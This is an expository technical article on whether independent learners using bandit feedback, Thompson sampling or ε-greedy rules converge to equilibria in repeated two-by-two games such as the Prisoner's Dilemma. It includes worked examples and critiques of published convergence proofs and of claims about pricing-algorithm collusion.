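# When two independent learners settle on an equilibrium of a repeated matrix game they see only through their own noisy payoffs

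## The setting: two learners, one unknown payoff table

Learning in games, a field between economics and computer science, studies what happens when two or more decision-makers play the same game many times and adjust their choices to the results. Its main question is whether they end up at an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The oldest model in the field is fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951. In this model, a player knows its own payoffs, counts how often its opponent has chosen each action, and plays the best reply to those frequencies.

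Many players do not know the payoffs, cannot see what the opponent does, and observe results that contain random noise. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, call this the minimal-information setting and add that such players may not even know that an opponent exists. The usual practical example is pricing software. A small online seller may let a program try out prices and keep the ones that earn most, without considering how rival sellers will respond. If a rival runs a similar program, each program learns from sales that depend partly on the prices the other is trying.

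### The game and its equilibria

In a matrix game (or bimatrix game), two players, called row and column, each choose one action at the same time. If row plays action i and column plays action j, then on average row receives A_ij and column receives B_ij. The first index is always row's action, so B_12 is column's average payoff when row plays action 1 and column plays action 2. In the repeated version, the players play the same game every round, and each payoff varies randomly around its mean. In *No Algorithmic Collusion in Two-Player Blindfolded Game with Thompson Sampling* (Chen, Gao and Xiong, 2024), for example, the noise is normally distributed with variance 1.

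The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, use the following payoffs, with row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row earns 1 more by defecting whatever column does: 4 instead of 3 if column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if column defects. The same holds for column, so defection is a dominant action for both players, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than any other action whatever the opponent does. Yet both would earn more if both cooperated (3 each) than if both defected (1 each). Many writers also require that players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot do better by taking turns at defecting. This condition holds here, since a player earns 4 over two rounds of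 taking turns and 6 over two rounds of joint cooperation. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) drop the condition in *The Illusion of Collusion* because learners that see only their own actions and payoffs cannot learn to take turns.

A pure equilibrium is a pair of actions, one per player, from which neither player gains by switching alone. It is strict if each player would lose by switching alone. Joint defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is strict because a player who switches to cooperating while the other defects drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. A player's own-action gap is the amount they would lose by switching alone. If the equilibrium is the pair (1,1), the row player's own-action gap is A_11 − A_21 and the column player's is B_11 − B_12.

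Some games have no pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails; row wins 1 if the coins match and column wins 1 if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is mixed, with both players choosing heads or tails with equal probability, and each choice then has an average payoff of one half. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. But at a mixed equilibrium, a player gets the same average payoff from each action it mixes, so it has no incentive to keep to the equilibrium probabilities.

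### What each player sees and stores

Under bandit feedback, a player sees after each round only its own action and noisy payoff. The term comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, contrasts it with full feedback, where the player also sees the payoff every other action would have given in that round. With bandit feedback, a player can learn about an action only by playing it, and each such trial uses up a round in which the player could have taken the action that looked best.

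*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes two ways of learning from such rounds. A joint-action learner observes the opponent's actions and estimates a payoff for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it keeps four estimates, and once these are roughly right, they show that defection has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. An independent learner assumes each of its actions has a fixed average payoff and ignores the other learner's effect on it, so it keeps only two estimates, one per action.

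These numbers are the action values. After playing an action, the learner moves that action's value part of the way towards the payoff it has just received:

new value = old value + step × (payoff − old value)

The step determines how long past payoffs affect the value. If the step is 1/N at the Nth play of the action, the value is the empirical mean, the average of all payoffs from that action. (Chen and colleagues use 1/(N+1), which is like starting with one imaginary payoff of zero; its influence soon disappears.) If the step is a constant α, older payoffs count for less. With α = 0.1, a payoff from 22 plays ago has about a tenth of the weight of the latest one.

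Against a fixed opponent, the empirical mean converges to the true average payoff, but the constant-step value does not. The textbook chapter *Model-Free Methods* gives the usual conditions for convergence. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the value can reach the true average from any starting point, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of the noise shrinks to zero. The sequence 1/N meets both conditions. A constant step fails the second, so with α = 0.1 and noise of variance 1, the value keeps fluctuating around the true average with a standard deviation of about 0.23. However, a constant step lets the value adjust faster when the opponent changes.

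This fading happens only when the learner plays the action, though. An action left unplayed for a thousand rounds keeps its old value under either rule, however much the opponent has changed. Wunder and colleagues find that an action can keep a high value in this way long after it has stopped being a good reply, and that in some games the players then cycle endlessly through preferred actions.

The greedy action is the one with the highest current value. A learner that always played it might never discover that another action is better, so learning rules include some exploration. Under the simplest rule, ε-greedy, the learner plays the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of its actions at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it plays the greedy one in 95% of rounds. Other rules lower ε over time, or explore more when the values are close together. Thompson sampling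 plays each action with the probability that it is the best, given the payoffs so far, so it explores less as evidence builds up.

### What may converge

When researchers report that two learners "converge", they may mean the values, the greedy actions, the strategies or the average of past play.

The values converge if each of them approaches a fixed number. The greedy actions converge if, after some round, none of them changes again. Douglas and colleagues use this second sense when they define learning to collude as both players valuing cooperation above defection from some round on. Last-iterate convergence, which Chen and colleagues prove, means that the players' strategies, the probabilities with which they choose their actions, settle down. The weakest claim is that the time average converges, meaning that the overall frequencies of the actions, counted from the first round, approach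 some limit even if the players' strategies keep changing.

A player's greedy action settles if its two values settle at different levels, but may keep switching if they settle at the same level. In Matching Pennies the correct values at equilibrium are tied, and Wunder and colleagues find that their learners can approximate the mixed equilibrium only by repeatedly switching greedy actions. They therefore count a learner as converged when the proportions of its actions over a short period stay within a fixed range. Even after its greedy action settles, a learner with a constant ε still chooses at random some of the time, so its strategy is not pure.

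Time averages can match an equilibrium even when play never settles. Suppose two players of Matching Pennies cycle through the four combinations of coins in a fixed order. Each shows heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but a player who noticed the pattern could win every round. The classical convergence guarantee for fictitious play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, concerns averages of this kind, because the beliefs that converge are frequencies of past actions.

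A more general guarantee covers "no-regret" learners, those who in the long run do at least as well as the best single action would have done against the same opponent choices. Hartline explains that if both players are no-regret learners, the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over pairs of actions that neither player would give up for one fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners would end up defecting in nearly every round, since a player who cooperates in any lasting share of rounds would have earned more by always defecting. Many simple learners lack this property, however. Hartline proves that every deterministic learning rule has some sequence of payoffs on which its regret per round, the average shortfall from the best single action, never vanishes. One rule he shows failing is to always play the action with the highest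 total so far, which is related to the value-based learners described above. For those learners, the outcome depends on the details of the rule and the game.

Play is equilibrium-consistent if each player's greedy action is its best reply to the other's greedy action. It also requires each player's value for each action, including the one not chosen, to equal that action's payoff against the other's equilibrium action. For an equilibrium at (1,1), the row player's values must be A_11 and A_21, and the column player's must be B_11 and B_12. Chen and colleagues prove convergence to this limit point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's values there are 1 for defection and 0 for cooperation.

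Players who never stop exploring can reach this point only approximately. If both prefer to defect and both use ε = 0.1, each meets a cooperating opponent in 5% of rounds. Defection is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 and cooperation 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Both values are slightly too high, but the difference is still 1, so the greedy action is still correct.

Two learners can also settle far from any equilibrium. Suppose both have stopped exploring and cooperate in every round, with a value of 3 for cooperation and an old value of 1.3 for defection. Their values, greedy actions and strategies have all converged. Either could earn 4 by defecting, but neither will discover this because neither will try it. This leaves open how a player could come to value defection at only 1.3 when it gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the opponent does.

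### Why an average can mislead

An action's empirical mean is an average over those rounds in which the learner played that action. It therefore reflects what the opponent did in just those rounds. Leaving payoff noise aside, row's value for action i is

V_i = Σ_j A_ij × (share of i-rounds in which column played j)

The shares can differ between row's two actions. If row cooperated mostly while column was cooperating and defected mostly while column was defecting, its two values reflect different behavior by column.

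Two histories of 100 rounds show how much this matters:

| | Matched history | Even history |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 45 | 25 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 5 | 25 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 5 | 25 |
| Both defect | 45 | 25 |
| Row's value of cooperation | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Row's value of defection | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the matched history, row cooperated 50 times and received 3 in 45 of those rounds and 0 in the other five, an average of 135/50 = 2.7. It also defected 50 times, receiving 4 in five rounds and 1 in the other 45, an average of 65/50 = 1.3. Cooperation therefore looks about twice as good as defection, the dominant action. In the even history, defection averages 1 more than cooperation, which is its true advantage. Both players cooperated in exactly half the rounds of each history, so the histories differ only in how often their choices matched.

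Cooperation can look better than defection even when the players' actions are not almost perfectly matched. Let p be the share of row's cooperative rounds in which column cooperated too, and q the share of row's defecting rounds in which column cooperated. Cooperation is then worth 3p and defection 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, so cooperation looks better whenever p exceeds q by more than one third. In a symmetric history of 100 rounds, that allows up to 16 mismatches of each kind. Douglas and colleagues, who base their analysis on how often the players' actions coincide ("synchronicity"), prove conversely that in every Prisoner's Dilemma, defection has the higher value if the two players' choices are uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

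Two players who cannot see each other can still make correlated choices. Claus and Boutilier observed that such correlations can emerge from the learning process without the agents being aware of them, and a simple drift over time is enough to produce them. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in the first 50 rounds and 0.1 in the next 50, always independently of the other. Within each half, defection earns the row player exactly 1 more than cooperation on average (3.7 against 2.7, then 1.3 against 0.3). But most of the row player's cooperative rounds fall in the first half, when the column player usually cooperates, and most of its defections fall in the second, when the column player usually defects. Over all 100 rounds, the expected counts are 41 joint cooperations, 41 joint defections and 9 of each mismatch. With those counts, cooperation earns the row player an average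 of 2.46 and defection 1.54.

More data reduces the error from payoff noise, which falls to about 0.14 after 50 plays of an action with variance 1. The error from uneven sampling persists, however much data there is, as long as the shares stay uneven. A constant step changes the form of this second error but does not remove it. Each action's estimated value then depends on the last few dozen rounds in which the learner played it, and for a rarely played action those rounds may be far back, when the opponent behaved differently. Exploration helps if it makes a player try both actions against the same opponent behaviour, so how a player explores matters as much as how often.

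The payoffs limit the distortion. Each value is an average of the payoffs in one row of the table, so it stays within that row's range. If an action's worst payoff exceeds the best payoff of every other action, its value is the highest whatever the pattern of sampling. Such an action is called obviously dominant, which is a stronger property than dominance. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is dominant but not obviously dominant. Its payoffs run from 1 to 4 and those of cooperation from 0 to 3, and the ranges overlap in every version of the game because joint cooperation always has a higher payoff than joint defection.

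## Thompson sampling in two-by-two games: a payoff-gap condition that guarantees convergence

Chen and colleagues prove that when both players in a two-by-two game use Thompson sampling, their play converges in the last iterate to the pure equilibrium with probability 1, provided the opponent's influence on each player's payoffs is small enough.

### How the players choose

Each player keeps a normal distribution for each of its two actions, which describes what it believes about the action's average payoff. Before the first round this distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. After N plays of the action, its mean is the sum of the payoffs divided by N + 1, and its variance is 1/(N + 1). In every round, the player:

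1. draws one random number from each of its two distributions;
2. plays the action with the higher number;
3. observes its own noisy payoff; and
4. updates the distribution of the action it played, leaving the other as it was.

The two players make their draws separately. (Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study a different use of the method, in which one central learner draws a whole payoff matrix and chooses both players' strategies from it.)

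Let x_1 and x_2 be the means of row's two distributions, which serve as its action values, and w_1 and w_2 their variances. The difference between row's two draws is normally distributed with mean x_1 − x_2 and variance w_1 + w_2, so row plays action 1 with probability

Φ( (x_1 − x_2) / √(w_1 + w_2) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose action 1 leads by 0.3. If row has played each action nine times, it plays action 1 with probability 0.75. After 99 plays of each, the probability is 0.98.

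Trials of the inferior action quickly become rare. If row has played action 1 so often that w_1 is negligible, and action 2 99 times, then with the same lead of 0.3 it tries action 2 about once in 740 rounds. After 199 plays of action 2, it does so about once in 90,000 rounds. Over n rounds, the number of such trials grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n.

Like any independent learner, a player using Thompson sampling ignores the opponent's effect on its payoffs. But Chen and colleagues point out that the players' choices are closely linked, because each player's choices affect the payoffs from which the other learns. It is therefore not obvious that play will settle.

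### The assumptions and the theorem

The theorem rests on three assumptions about the payoff table. There are no ties, meaning that whatever the opponent plays, a player's two actions have different average payoffs. There is exactly one pure equilibrium, which is taken to be (1,1). In a two-by-two game without ties, this implies that at least one player has a dominant action. The last assumption is the payoff-gap condition:

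|A_12 − A_11| + |A_22 − A_21| < A_11 − A_21

|B_21 − B_11| + |B_22 − B_12| < B_11 − B_12

The left side of the first line measures how much row's payoff from each of its two actions changes when column switches actions, and adds the two amounts. The right side is row's own-action gap. Row's own choice must therefore affect its payoff more than column's choice does, and the second line requires the same for column.

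Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that the row player's two values converge to A_11 and A_21, and the column player's to B_11 and B_12. The variances shrink to zero, and each player's probability of playing action 1 approaches 1. They give no rate of convergence. They call the payoff-gap condition "somewhat artificial" and leave open whether the players would converge without it.

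### How the proof works

The proof first shows that each player plays both actions infinitely often. Suppose row played action 1 only finitely many times. The variance of action 1 would then stop shrinking and its value would stop changing. The value of action 2 would also stay bounded, because the noise averages out. Action 2's lead, measured in standard deviations of the difference between the draws, would therefore be bounded, so row's probability of playing action 1 would stay above a positive constant in every round. Row would then play action 1 infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition. This step holds however the opponent behaves and does not use the payoff-gap condition.

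It follows that the step sizes meet the usual conditions for convergence, an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. An action's steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with zeros in the rounds when the player chose the other action, and the zeros change neither sum. Given the history, the unpredictable part of row's payoff from action i has mean zero and variance at most 1 + (A_i1 − A_i2)²/4. The 1 comes from the payoff noise and the rest from row's uncertainty about column's action.

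Chen and colleagues next show that the values stay away from a tie. They divide the distance between row's value for action i and its limit A_i1 into three parts. The first two, due to the starting value and the accumulated noise, shrink to zero. The third comes from column's plays of action 2 and cannot exceed |A_i2 − A_i1|, because even if column always played action 2, the value would only move to A_i2. After enough rounds, row's value for action 1 is therefore within |A_12 − A_11| of A_11, and its value for action 2 is within |A_22 − A_21| of A_21, up to an arbitrarily small error. The payoff-gap condition keeps these two ranges apart, so action 1 leads by at least a fixed margin from some round onwards, though that round depends on chance and may come late.

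Ties matter because a tiny change in the values near a tie has a large effect on play. After 10,000 plays of each action, raising the lead of action 1 from 0 to 0.01 raises the probability of playing it from 50% to 76%, and this sensitivity increases without limit as the number of plays grows. If action 1 already leads by 0.1, the same increase has practically no effect.

Once both players are past this region, the process is a contraction. A small change in column's values hardly alters column's choices, and so hardly alters row's expected payoffs. Chen and colleagues show that after enough rounds, the distance between each expected payoff and its limit is at most half the largest distance between any value or variance and its own limit. Each value is drawn towards the expected payoff, so the distances shrink to zero. They prove this last step using a theorem from Tsitsiklis's 1994 study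 of Q-learning, a related method for updating action values.

Most of this work would be unnecessary if standard stochastic approximation applied. This is the general theory of values that move in small, noisy steps, and it usually replaces the random process by a smooth differential equation. Chen and colleagues explain why three existing versions fail here:

- The version with two time scales allows some values to move faster than others, but all of them must move in every round. Under Thompson sampling, the value of the inferior action stands still most of the time.
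- The asynchronous version allows values to move in different rounds, but they must do so with frequencies of the same order. Here, one action accounts for nearly all rounds and the other for a logarithmic number.
- Tsitsiklis's theorem, which follows individual sample paths, requires that expected payoffs respond to the values with limited sensitivity. At a tie, the sensitivity is unlimited.

### What the condition requires of the game

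Chen and colleagues interpret the condition to mean that the equilibrium payoff cannot be much worse than the others. A short calculation, which they do not give, shows that it implies more. Row's lowest payoff from action 1 is at least A_11 − |A_12 − A_11|, and its highest payoff from action 2 is at most A_21 + |A_22 − A_21|. Under the condition, the first bound exceeds the second, so action 1 is obviously dominant for row. The same holds for column.

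No Prisoner's Dilemma can satisfy this condition, because defection is never obviously dominant. With payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the column player's influence on the row player's payoffs totals 6, while the row player's own-action gap is 1.

No other outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium (1,1), because in every other outcome at least one player plays action 2 and earns less than it would at (1,1).

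This limits what the theorem can contribute to the debate on pricing algorithms. The paper has "No Algorithmic Collusion" in its title, and its opening example has two firms that would each charge $10 in equilibrium and collude by both charging more. A game with these two prices violates the condition if both firms earn more at the higher price, which is the point of colluding. The paper also suggests that requiring more transparency from firms may backfire, since the algorithms that colluded in earlier studies typically had access to their competitors' past actions. The theorem gives little support to this, because it covers only games in which firms gain nothing from colluding.

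### A shorter argument that covers more games

The payoff-gap condition is also stricter than obvious dominance. Suppose action 1 gives row a payoff of 1 if column plays action 1 and 5 if column plays action 2, while action 2 always gives row 0. Action 1 is obviously dominant for row, and a switch by column from action 1 to action 2 only makes it more attractive. Yet the condition fails because column's influence, 4, exceeds row's own-action gap, 1.

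Obvious dominance is enough for convergence. The argument below uses only one result from Chen and colleagues, that each player plays both actions infinitely often.

Since row plays both actions infinitely often, the noise in its two averages disappears, and each average ends up within the range of its action's mean payoffs. If action 1 is obviously dominant, its average therefore eventually exceeds action 2's by at least a fixed margin, whatever column does. The variances shrink to zero while this gap remains, so row's probability of playing action 1 approaches 1. The same reasoning applies to column.

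We still have to show that the values converge to the right numbers, which doesn't require a contraction. When row tries action 2, column draws its action independently, and by then column plays action 1 with probability close to 1. Row's average payoff therefore converges to A_21 for action 2 and to A_11 for action 1.

Obvious dominance for one player is in fact sufficient if the other has a strict best reply. Suppose only row's action 1 is obviously dominant. Row's probability of playing it approaches 1, as before. Column still plays both of its actions infinitely often and nearly always meets row's action 1, so its values approach B_11 and B_12. Since B_11 is larger, column settles on action 1 as well. The following game, with row's payoff first, is an example:

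| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 5, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 8 |

Row earns at least 4 from action 1 and at most 2 from action 2. Column has no dominant action, since it does better with action 2 when row plays action 2. Row's influence on column's payoffs totals 10, while column's own-action gap is 2, so column is far from meeting the payoff-gap condition. Two Thompson samplers still converge to (1,1) in this game.

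Suppose all eight payoffs in a two-by-two game are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Then three quarters of games have exactly one pure equilibrium. Both players have an obviously dominant action in one ninth of games, and at least one player has one in five ninths. The published condition therefore covers at most 15% of the games with a single pure equilibrium, and the one-sided argument covers 74%. Neither result covers any Prisoner's Dilemma, because even the one-sided argument never applies to a game in which another outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium. The player with the obviously dominant action would get less in any outcome where it switched actions, and if only the other player switched, that player would get less than from its best reply.

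### Why the players must explore separately

The value of a rarely tried action reaches its equilibrium level only if the players explore in different rounds. In the first game that Chen and colleagues simulate, row's payoff from action 2 is 0.2 against column's action 1 and 0.3 against column's action 2. If the players explore separately, column is nearly always playing action 1 when row tries action 2, so row's value for action 2 approaches 0.2, whereas it would approach 0.3 if they always explored together.

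In that game the difference does no harm, because row's action 1 pays at least 0.4. Where both players have obviously dominant actions, they rank their actions correctly even if they explore together. The one-sided argument can fail in that case. In the game in the table above, suppose that row tried action 2 whenever column did. Column would then receive 8 from its trials, compared with 3 from its usual action, and would abandon the equilibrium, even though action 2 pays only 1 against row's usual action.

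Separate random draws rule this out, but sellers who run copies of one program from the same random seed might not have separate draws.

### Thompson sampling in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Thompson sampling may still lead to joint defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the theorem does not apply, and separate exploration is a reason to expect this. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1, and both players defect in the first round and then cooperate for a long time. If we leave the noise out of the arithmetic, Row's value for cooperation is close to 3, with almost no variance. Row's value for defection is 0.5, with a variance of 0.5, because it is based on a single payoff of 1.

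Row then defects with probability about 0.0002, or roughly once in 5,000 rounds. When it does, column is almost certainly cooperating and row receives 4. This raises row's value for defection to 1.67 and its probability of defecting again to about 0.01. That probability is 0.07 after a second such trial and 0.19 after a third. After the sixth, the value of defection is 3.125, higher than that of cooperation.

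Joint cooperation therefore cannot last forever, and the same reasoning gives a more general result. Suppose column's probability of cooperating approaches any fixed number c. Row plays both actions infinitely often and samples independently of column, so its estimated value for cooperation approaches 3c and its estimated value for defection approaches 1 + 3c. Defection's value is higher by 1, so row's probability of defecting approaches 1. Column then faces a player who nearly always defects, and ends up defecting too. So if either player's strategy settles, both players settle on the equilibrium. Douglas and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that keep a fixed minimum probability on every action. Thompson sampling has no such minimum, but trying each action infinitely often, independently of the other player, has the same effect.

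This argument cannot rule out that the two strategies keep changing forever. The payoff ranges of cooperation and defection overlap, so the two values can enter a region where they are close together and tiny changes in them have large effects on play. Chen and colleagues prove convergence by showing that the players leave this region for good, but nothing in the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma guarantees that they will. Chen and colleagues call the question open in their conclusion, and as of December 2026 no later paper appears to have answered it.

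Even when the players are certain to stop cooperating eventually, they may take a very long time to do so. Suppose they have produced the matched history of 100 rounds described earlier, in which cooperation looked about twice as good to row as defection. Row's probability of defecting in the next round is then about two in a trillion. Such a closely matched history is very unlikely because the players draw separately, but if it did occur, they would keep cooperating for longer than anyone could run a simulation.

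### The simulations

Chen and colleagues simulate one game that satisfies the payoff-gap condition and one Prisoner's Dilemma that does not:

| | First game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Row's payoffs from action 1 (against column's 1, 2) | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Row's payoffs from action 2 (against column's 1, 2) | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.4 |
| Column's influence on row's payoffs | 0.2 | 0.6 |
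| Row's own-action gap | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Row's influence on column's payoffs | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Column's own-action gap | 0.4 | 0.1 |

They run each game for 300,000 rounds under two sets of initial beliefs. In one set, every distribution starts with mean 0. In the other, the starting means favor the wrong action. The row player starts with means of 0.2 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2, and the column player with 0.4 and 0.5. All starting variances are 1. They plot one random run for each game and set of beliefs, and in all four runs both players' probabilities of playing action 1 approach 1.

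The two runs of the first game illustrate what the theorem already guarantees, so the evidence that convergence extends beyond the condition is two runs of a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Two successes do not establish much, because even if three runs in four failed to converge, two randomly chosen runs would both converge about one time in sixteen.

This game is also an easy test. The payoffs differ by at most 0.4, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 24 plays of each action, a player whose values differ by 0.1 still chooses the better-looking action only 64% of the time. Early play is thus close to random, and the players collect many rounds in which their choices are nearly independent. The averages from these rounds reflect the true advantage of defection. The unfavorable starting beliefs add little difficulty, because a starting mean counts for no more than one observed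 payoff. A starting mean of 0.6 adds only 0.006 to the value after 99 plays.

A harder test would use payoff differences large compared with the noise, so that a few lucky rounds of joint cooperation could make both players nearly stop exploring. It would also need many runs and a count of how many reached the equilibrium by a given round.

### Convergence when players affect each other only weakly

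The idea behind the payoff-gap condition, that convergence is easier if the opponent has little influence, also appears in a more general setting. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (Hamed, Marden and Shamma, 2026) studies stochastic games, in which the environment's state changes over time. The players do not see the state or each other's actions. Each player builds a simple statistical model of the signals it receives, uses the model to calculate the value of each action, and plays the one with the highest value. It then updates the model to match the signals that the new strategies produce.

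In an empirical evidence equilibrium, each player acts optimally given its model, and each model matches the long-run frequencies of the signals. In a one-shot matrix game, this is the same as an ordinary equilibrium.

Hamed and colleagues measure coupling by how much the players' actions can shift the probabilities of the next state. If these probabilities did not depend on actions, each player would face a fixed learning problem and would converge. Hamed and colleagues prove that the players still converge when coupling is weak enough, as long as an equilibrium exists at which every player's best action beats its second-best by a positive margin in every situation. When coupling is weak, a change in the others' strategies barely changes a player's model, so it barely changes the player's action values. If the change in values is too small to close the margin, the best action stays the same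 and the process converges.

Row meets its part of the payoff-gap condition if column's choice of action changes each of row's payoffs by less than half of row's own-action gap. When players care about the future, their payoffs must depend less on each other's actions, because an error in the model then also affects the value of later rounds. In Hamed and colleagues' bound, a model error counts about eleven times as much when players value the next round at 0.7 of the present one as when they ignore the future.

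Their numerical example has two players and four environment states. A parameter α determines how strongly actions affect the environment, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The strategies converge at α = 0.9, but the second player's strategy cycles at α = 1. Coupling is not weak at α = 0.9, and the authors report that convergence is common well beyond the range their theorem covers. Like the payoff-gap condition, weak coupling is sufficient for convergence but often unnecessary.

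The comparison is limited, though, because the players in this model know the exact long-run frequencies of their signals before each change of strategy. They never have to explore or estimate anything from noisy payoffs. Most of the proof for Thompson sampling deals with a difficulty that this result leaves out, which is that a player must keep learning about an action it hardly ever plays.

### One Thompson sampler with wrong models

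A Thompson sampler whose models of its environment are wrong can fail to settle even without an opponent. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes a single decision-maker who chooses between two actions in an unchanging environment. The decision-maker considers two models, possibly both wrong, each of which predicts the average payoff of both actions. In each round, it picks a model at random according to its current beliefs and plays the action with the higher predicted payoff under that model.

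If the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which model better fits the data from each action:

- If each model fits better when the decision-maker follows its advice, beliefs lock on to one of the models. Early luck decides which, and the decision-maker may end up playing the worse action for ever.
- If one model fits better under both actions, beliefs converge to that model.
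- If each model fits worse when the decision-maker follows its advice, beliefs never settle. They keep fluctuating, and the decision-maker goes on playing both actions.

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a monopolist who misjudges how strongly demand reacts to price. Suppose true demand is 15 − 2p at price p, while the monopolist considers the models 12 − p and 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second. At a price of 6 the monopolist sells 3 units on average, which is closer to the second model's forecast of 2 than to the first's 6. At a price of 4 it sells 7 units on average, which is closer to the first model's forecast of 8 than to the second's 4. Sales at each price therefore favor the model under which the other price is best, so the monopolist keeps switching between the two prices indefinitely, although demand never changes.

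The players in what Chen and colleagues call the blindfolded game make a different mistake. They assume that each action's average payoff stays the same while the opponent learns. This is their only mistake, because they keep a separate distribution for each action, and two free averages can match any fixed pair of payoffs. Keeping separate distributions also prevents them from locking on to one action by accident. A player learns nothing about action 2 from the payoffs of action 1, so it remains uncertain about action 2 until it tries it again, and this uncertainty makes it play both actions infinitely often. The monopolist lacks this protection because sales at one price also change its beliefs about the other. When its beliefs lock on to one model, it can stop trying the other price altogether.

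## The Prisoner's Dilemma played by learners that average all their payoffs

The convergence results for Thompson sampling do not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. Douglas and colleagues study that game, but they leave out Thompson sampling because it needs a prior belief about the payoffs. Their players also value each action at the average of its past payoffs, but choose between actions by simpler rules. The outcome depends largely on the rule. Players who never stop exploring at random tend to end up defecting, while two players who use the same rule with no randomness end up cooperating. If random exploration dies out, either can happen.

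Douglas and colleagues call the two actions a high price and a low price, which correspond to cooperation and defection. They scale the payoffs so that a player who cooperates against a defector receives 0 and the defector receives 1. Joint cooperation pays each player β and joint defection pays each γ, with 1 > β > γ > 0. Dividing the familiar payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 by four gives β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, which the examples below use unless otherwise noted. The proofs assume noiseless payoffs.

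### How often the players' choices must match

Let ξ_C be the share of row's cooperative rounds in which column also cooperated, and ξ_D the share of row's defecting rounds in which column also defected. Douglas and colleagues call these shares synchronicity. They determine row's two action values:

V_C = βξ_C

V_D = γξ_D + 1 × (1 − ξ_D) = 1 − (1 − γ)ξ_D

Cooperation therefore looks better to row exactly when

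βξ_C + (1 − γ)ξ_D > 1

This condition shows why defection always looks better when play is uncorrelated. Suppose column cooperates in the same share c of rounds whichever action row takes. Then ξ_C = c and ξ_D = 1 − c, and the left side becomes βc + (1 − γ)(1 − c). This is a weighted average of β and 1 − γ, which are both below 1, so it is below 1 too. The positive correlation needed to meet the condition depends on the payoffs, and a slight correlation is enough if β is close to 1 and γ is close to 0.

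The total number of matches does not determine which action looks better. Douglas and colleagues compare two histories of 12 rounds in a game with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. In the first, the players cooperate together ten times and never defect together, and each defects once against a cooperating opponent. Row's value is 0.45 for cooperation and 1 for defection. In the second, they cooperate together five times and defect together five times, again with one mismatch of each kind. Row's value is 0.42 for cooperation and 0.38 for defection. Both histories contain ten matches, but cooperation looks better only in the second, where the joint defections pull down the average for defection.

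*Less than meets the eye* (2024), a conference abstract, similarly attributes the high prices that some reinforcement learners reach in simulated markets to simultaneous experiments and slow learning. Earlier work had attributed them to strategies of reward and punishment.

### Random exploration that never stops

Under ε-greedy with a constant ε, each player keeps exploring at a fixed rate forever. Douglas and colleagues state that two such players never learn to cooperate, whatever the payoffs and whatever ε each player uses.

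Their proof distinguishes four regimes, one for each combination of greedy actions, and asks where row's values would go if a regime lasted. Column then plays its greedy action with probability 1 − ε/2 in every round, independently of row. With ε = 0.1, row's averages approach the following values:

| Column's greedy action | Row's value of cooperation | Row's value of defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.7125 | 0.9625 |
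| Defect | 0.0375 | 0.2875 |

Defection has the higher expected payoff whether the other player cooperates or defects, so a player that prefers cooperation must eventually switch. Every regime except joint defection therefore ends. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the players converge to joint defection and then cooperate only when they explore.

This conclusion does not follow. The proof shows that no other regime can last forever, but it does not limit how often players can leave a regime and return to it. It also does not show that they stay in joint defection once they reach it. The values in the table are limits, and the order of the two actions can reverse while their averages approach those limits. Suppose each player has cooperated 1,000 times with an average payoff of 0.71 and defected 50 times with an average of 0.72. Both now prefer defection. After two rounds of joint defection,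 which pay 0.25 each, the average for defection falls to 0.70 and both players go back to cooperating.

Players who always switched together could continue like this indefinitely. Suppose both prefer cooperation in half of all rounds and defection in the other half, and explore separately with ε = 0.1 throughout. Cooperation then averages 0.68 and defection 0.32. The two values become equal when both players prefer cooperation in 97% of rounds. If they preferred it more often, defection would look better and they would switch back to it. If they preferred it somewhat less often, cooperation would look better and they would return to cooperating.

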